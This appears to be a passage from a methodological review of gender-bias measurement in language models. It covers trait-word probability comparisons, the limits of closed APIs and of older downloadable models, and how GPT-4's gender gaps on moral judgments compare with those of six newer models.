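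The design would still suit gendered traits. A researcher could compare the probabilities a model assigns to "compassionate" in otherwise identical descriptions of a man and a woman, then have the model choose one of the two people for a job that requires compassion. Repeating this for many traits would show whether the traits with the largest probability gaps also produce the most unequal choices.

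### Limits of access and model age

Such a study is difficult to run on a current assistant because an instruction-tuned model may begin its answer with a full sentence or a request for more information, leaving "she" or "kind" with almost no probability at the tested position. Chen and colleagues restricted their gender shifts to base models for this reason. A researcher can still calculate the ratio of two tiny probabilities, but it describes answers the assistant would almost never give. Limiting the model to a list of options solves this problem but changes the task. Havinga also cites research showing that first-token probabilities often do not match the answer a model goes on to write.

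Many commercial services return only text, or probabilities for a few of the most likely next tokens, so researchers cannot use them to compute the loss of a sentence they supply. Guey and colleagues left out CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet because their shared commercial interface could not provide the access these tests need. Decision models do return probabilities, but only for the permitted answers. Jev, the one closed model in Havinga's study, reports these probabilities in steps of 0.01, which is far too coarse for most adjectives. It also changed its top answer in 135 of 9,450 identical requests.

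Most results on trait words therefore come from downloadable models, many of them old. The seven masked models that Shrestha and colleagues tested date from 2018 and 2019. Llama 3.1 8B appeared in 2024 and was small even then. The scores remain relevant to systems that still use these models but are poor evidence about the assistants most people use in late 2026.

Havinga's study tested six newer models for two gender gaps found earlier in GPT-4. One gap persisted and the other shrank sharply, which nobody could have predicted from the GPT-4 results alone. GPT-4 had judged harassing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse more acceptable than harassing a woman, by 2.34 points on a seven-point scale. All six newer models showed a gap in the same direction, and in one it was larger, at 2.76 points. But in a story about violence between a man and a woman, GPT-4's gap was 4.65 points, while the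 gaps in the newer models ranged from 0.00 to 0.88.
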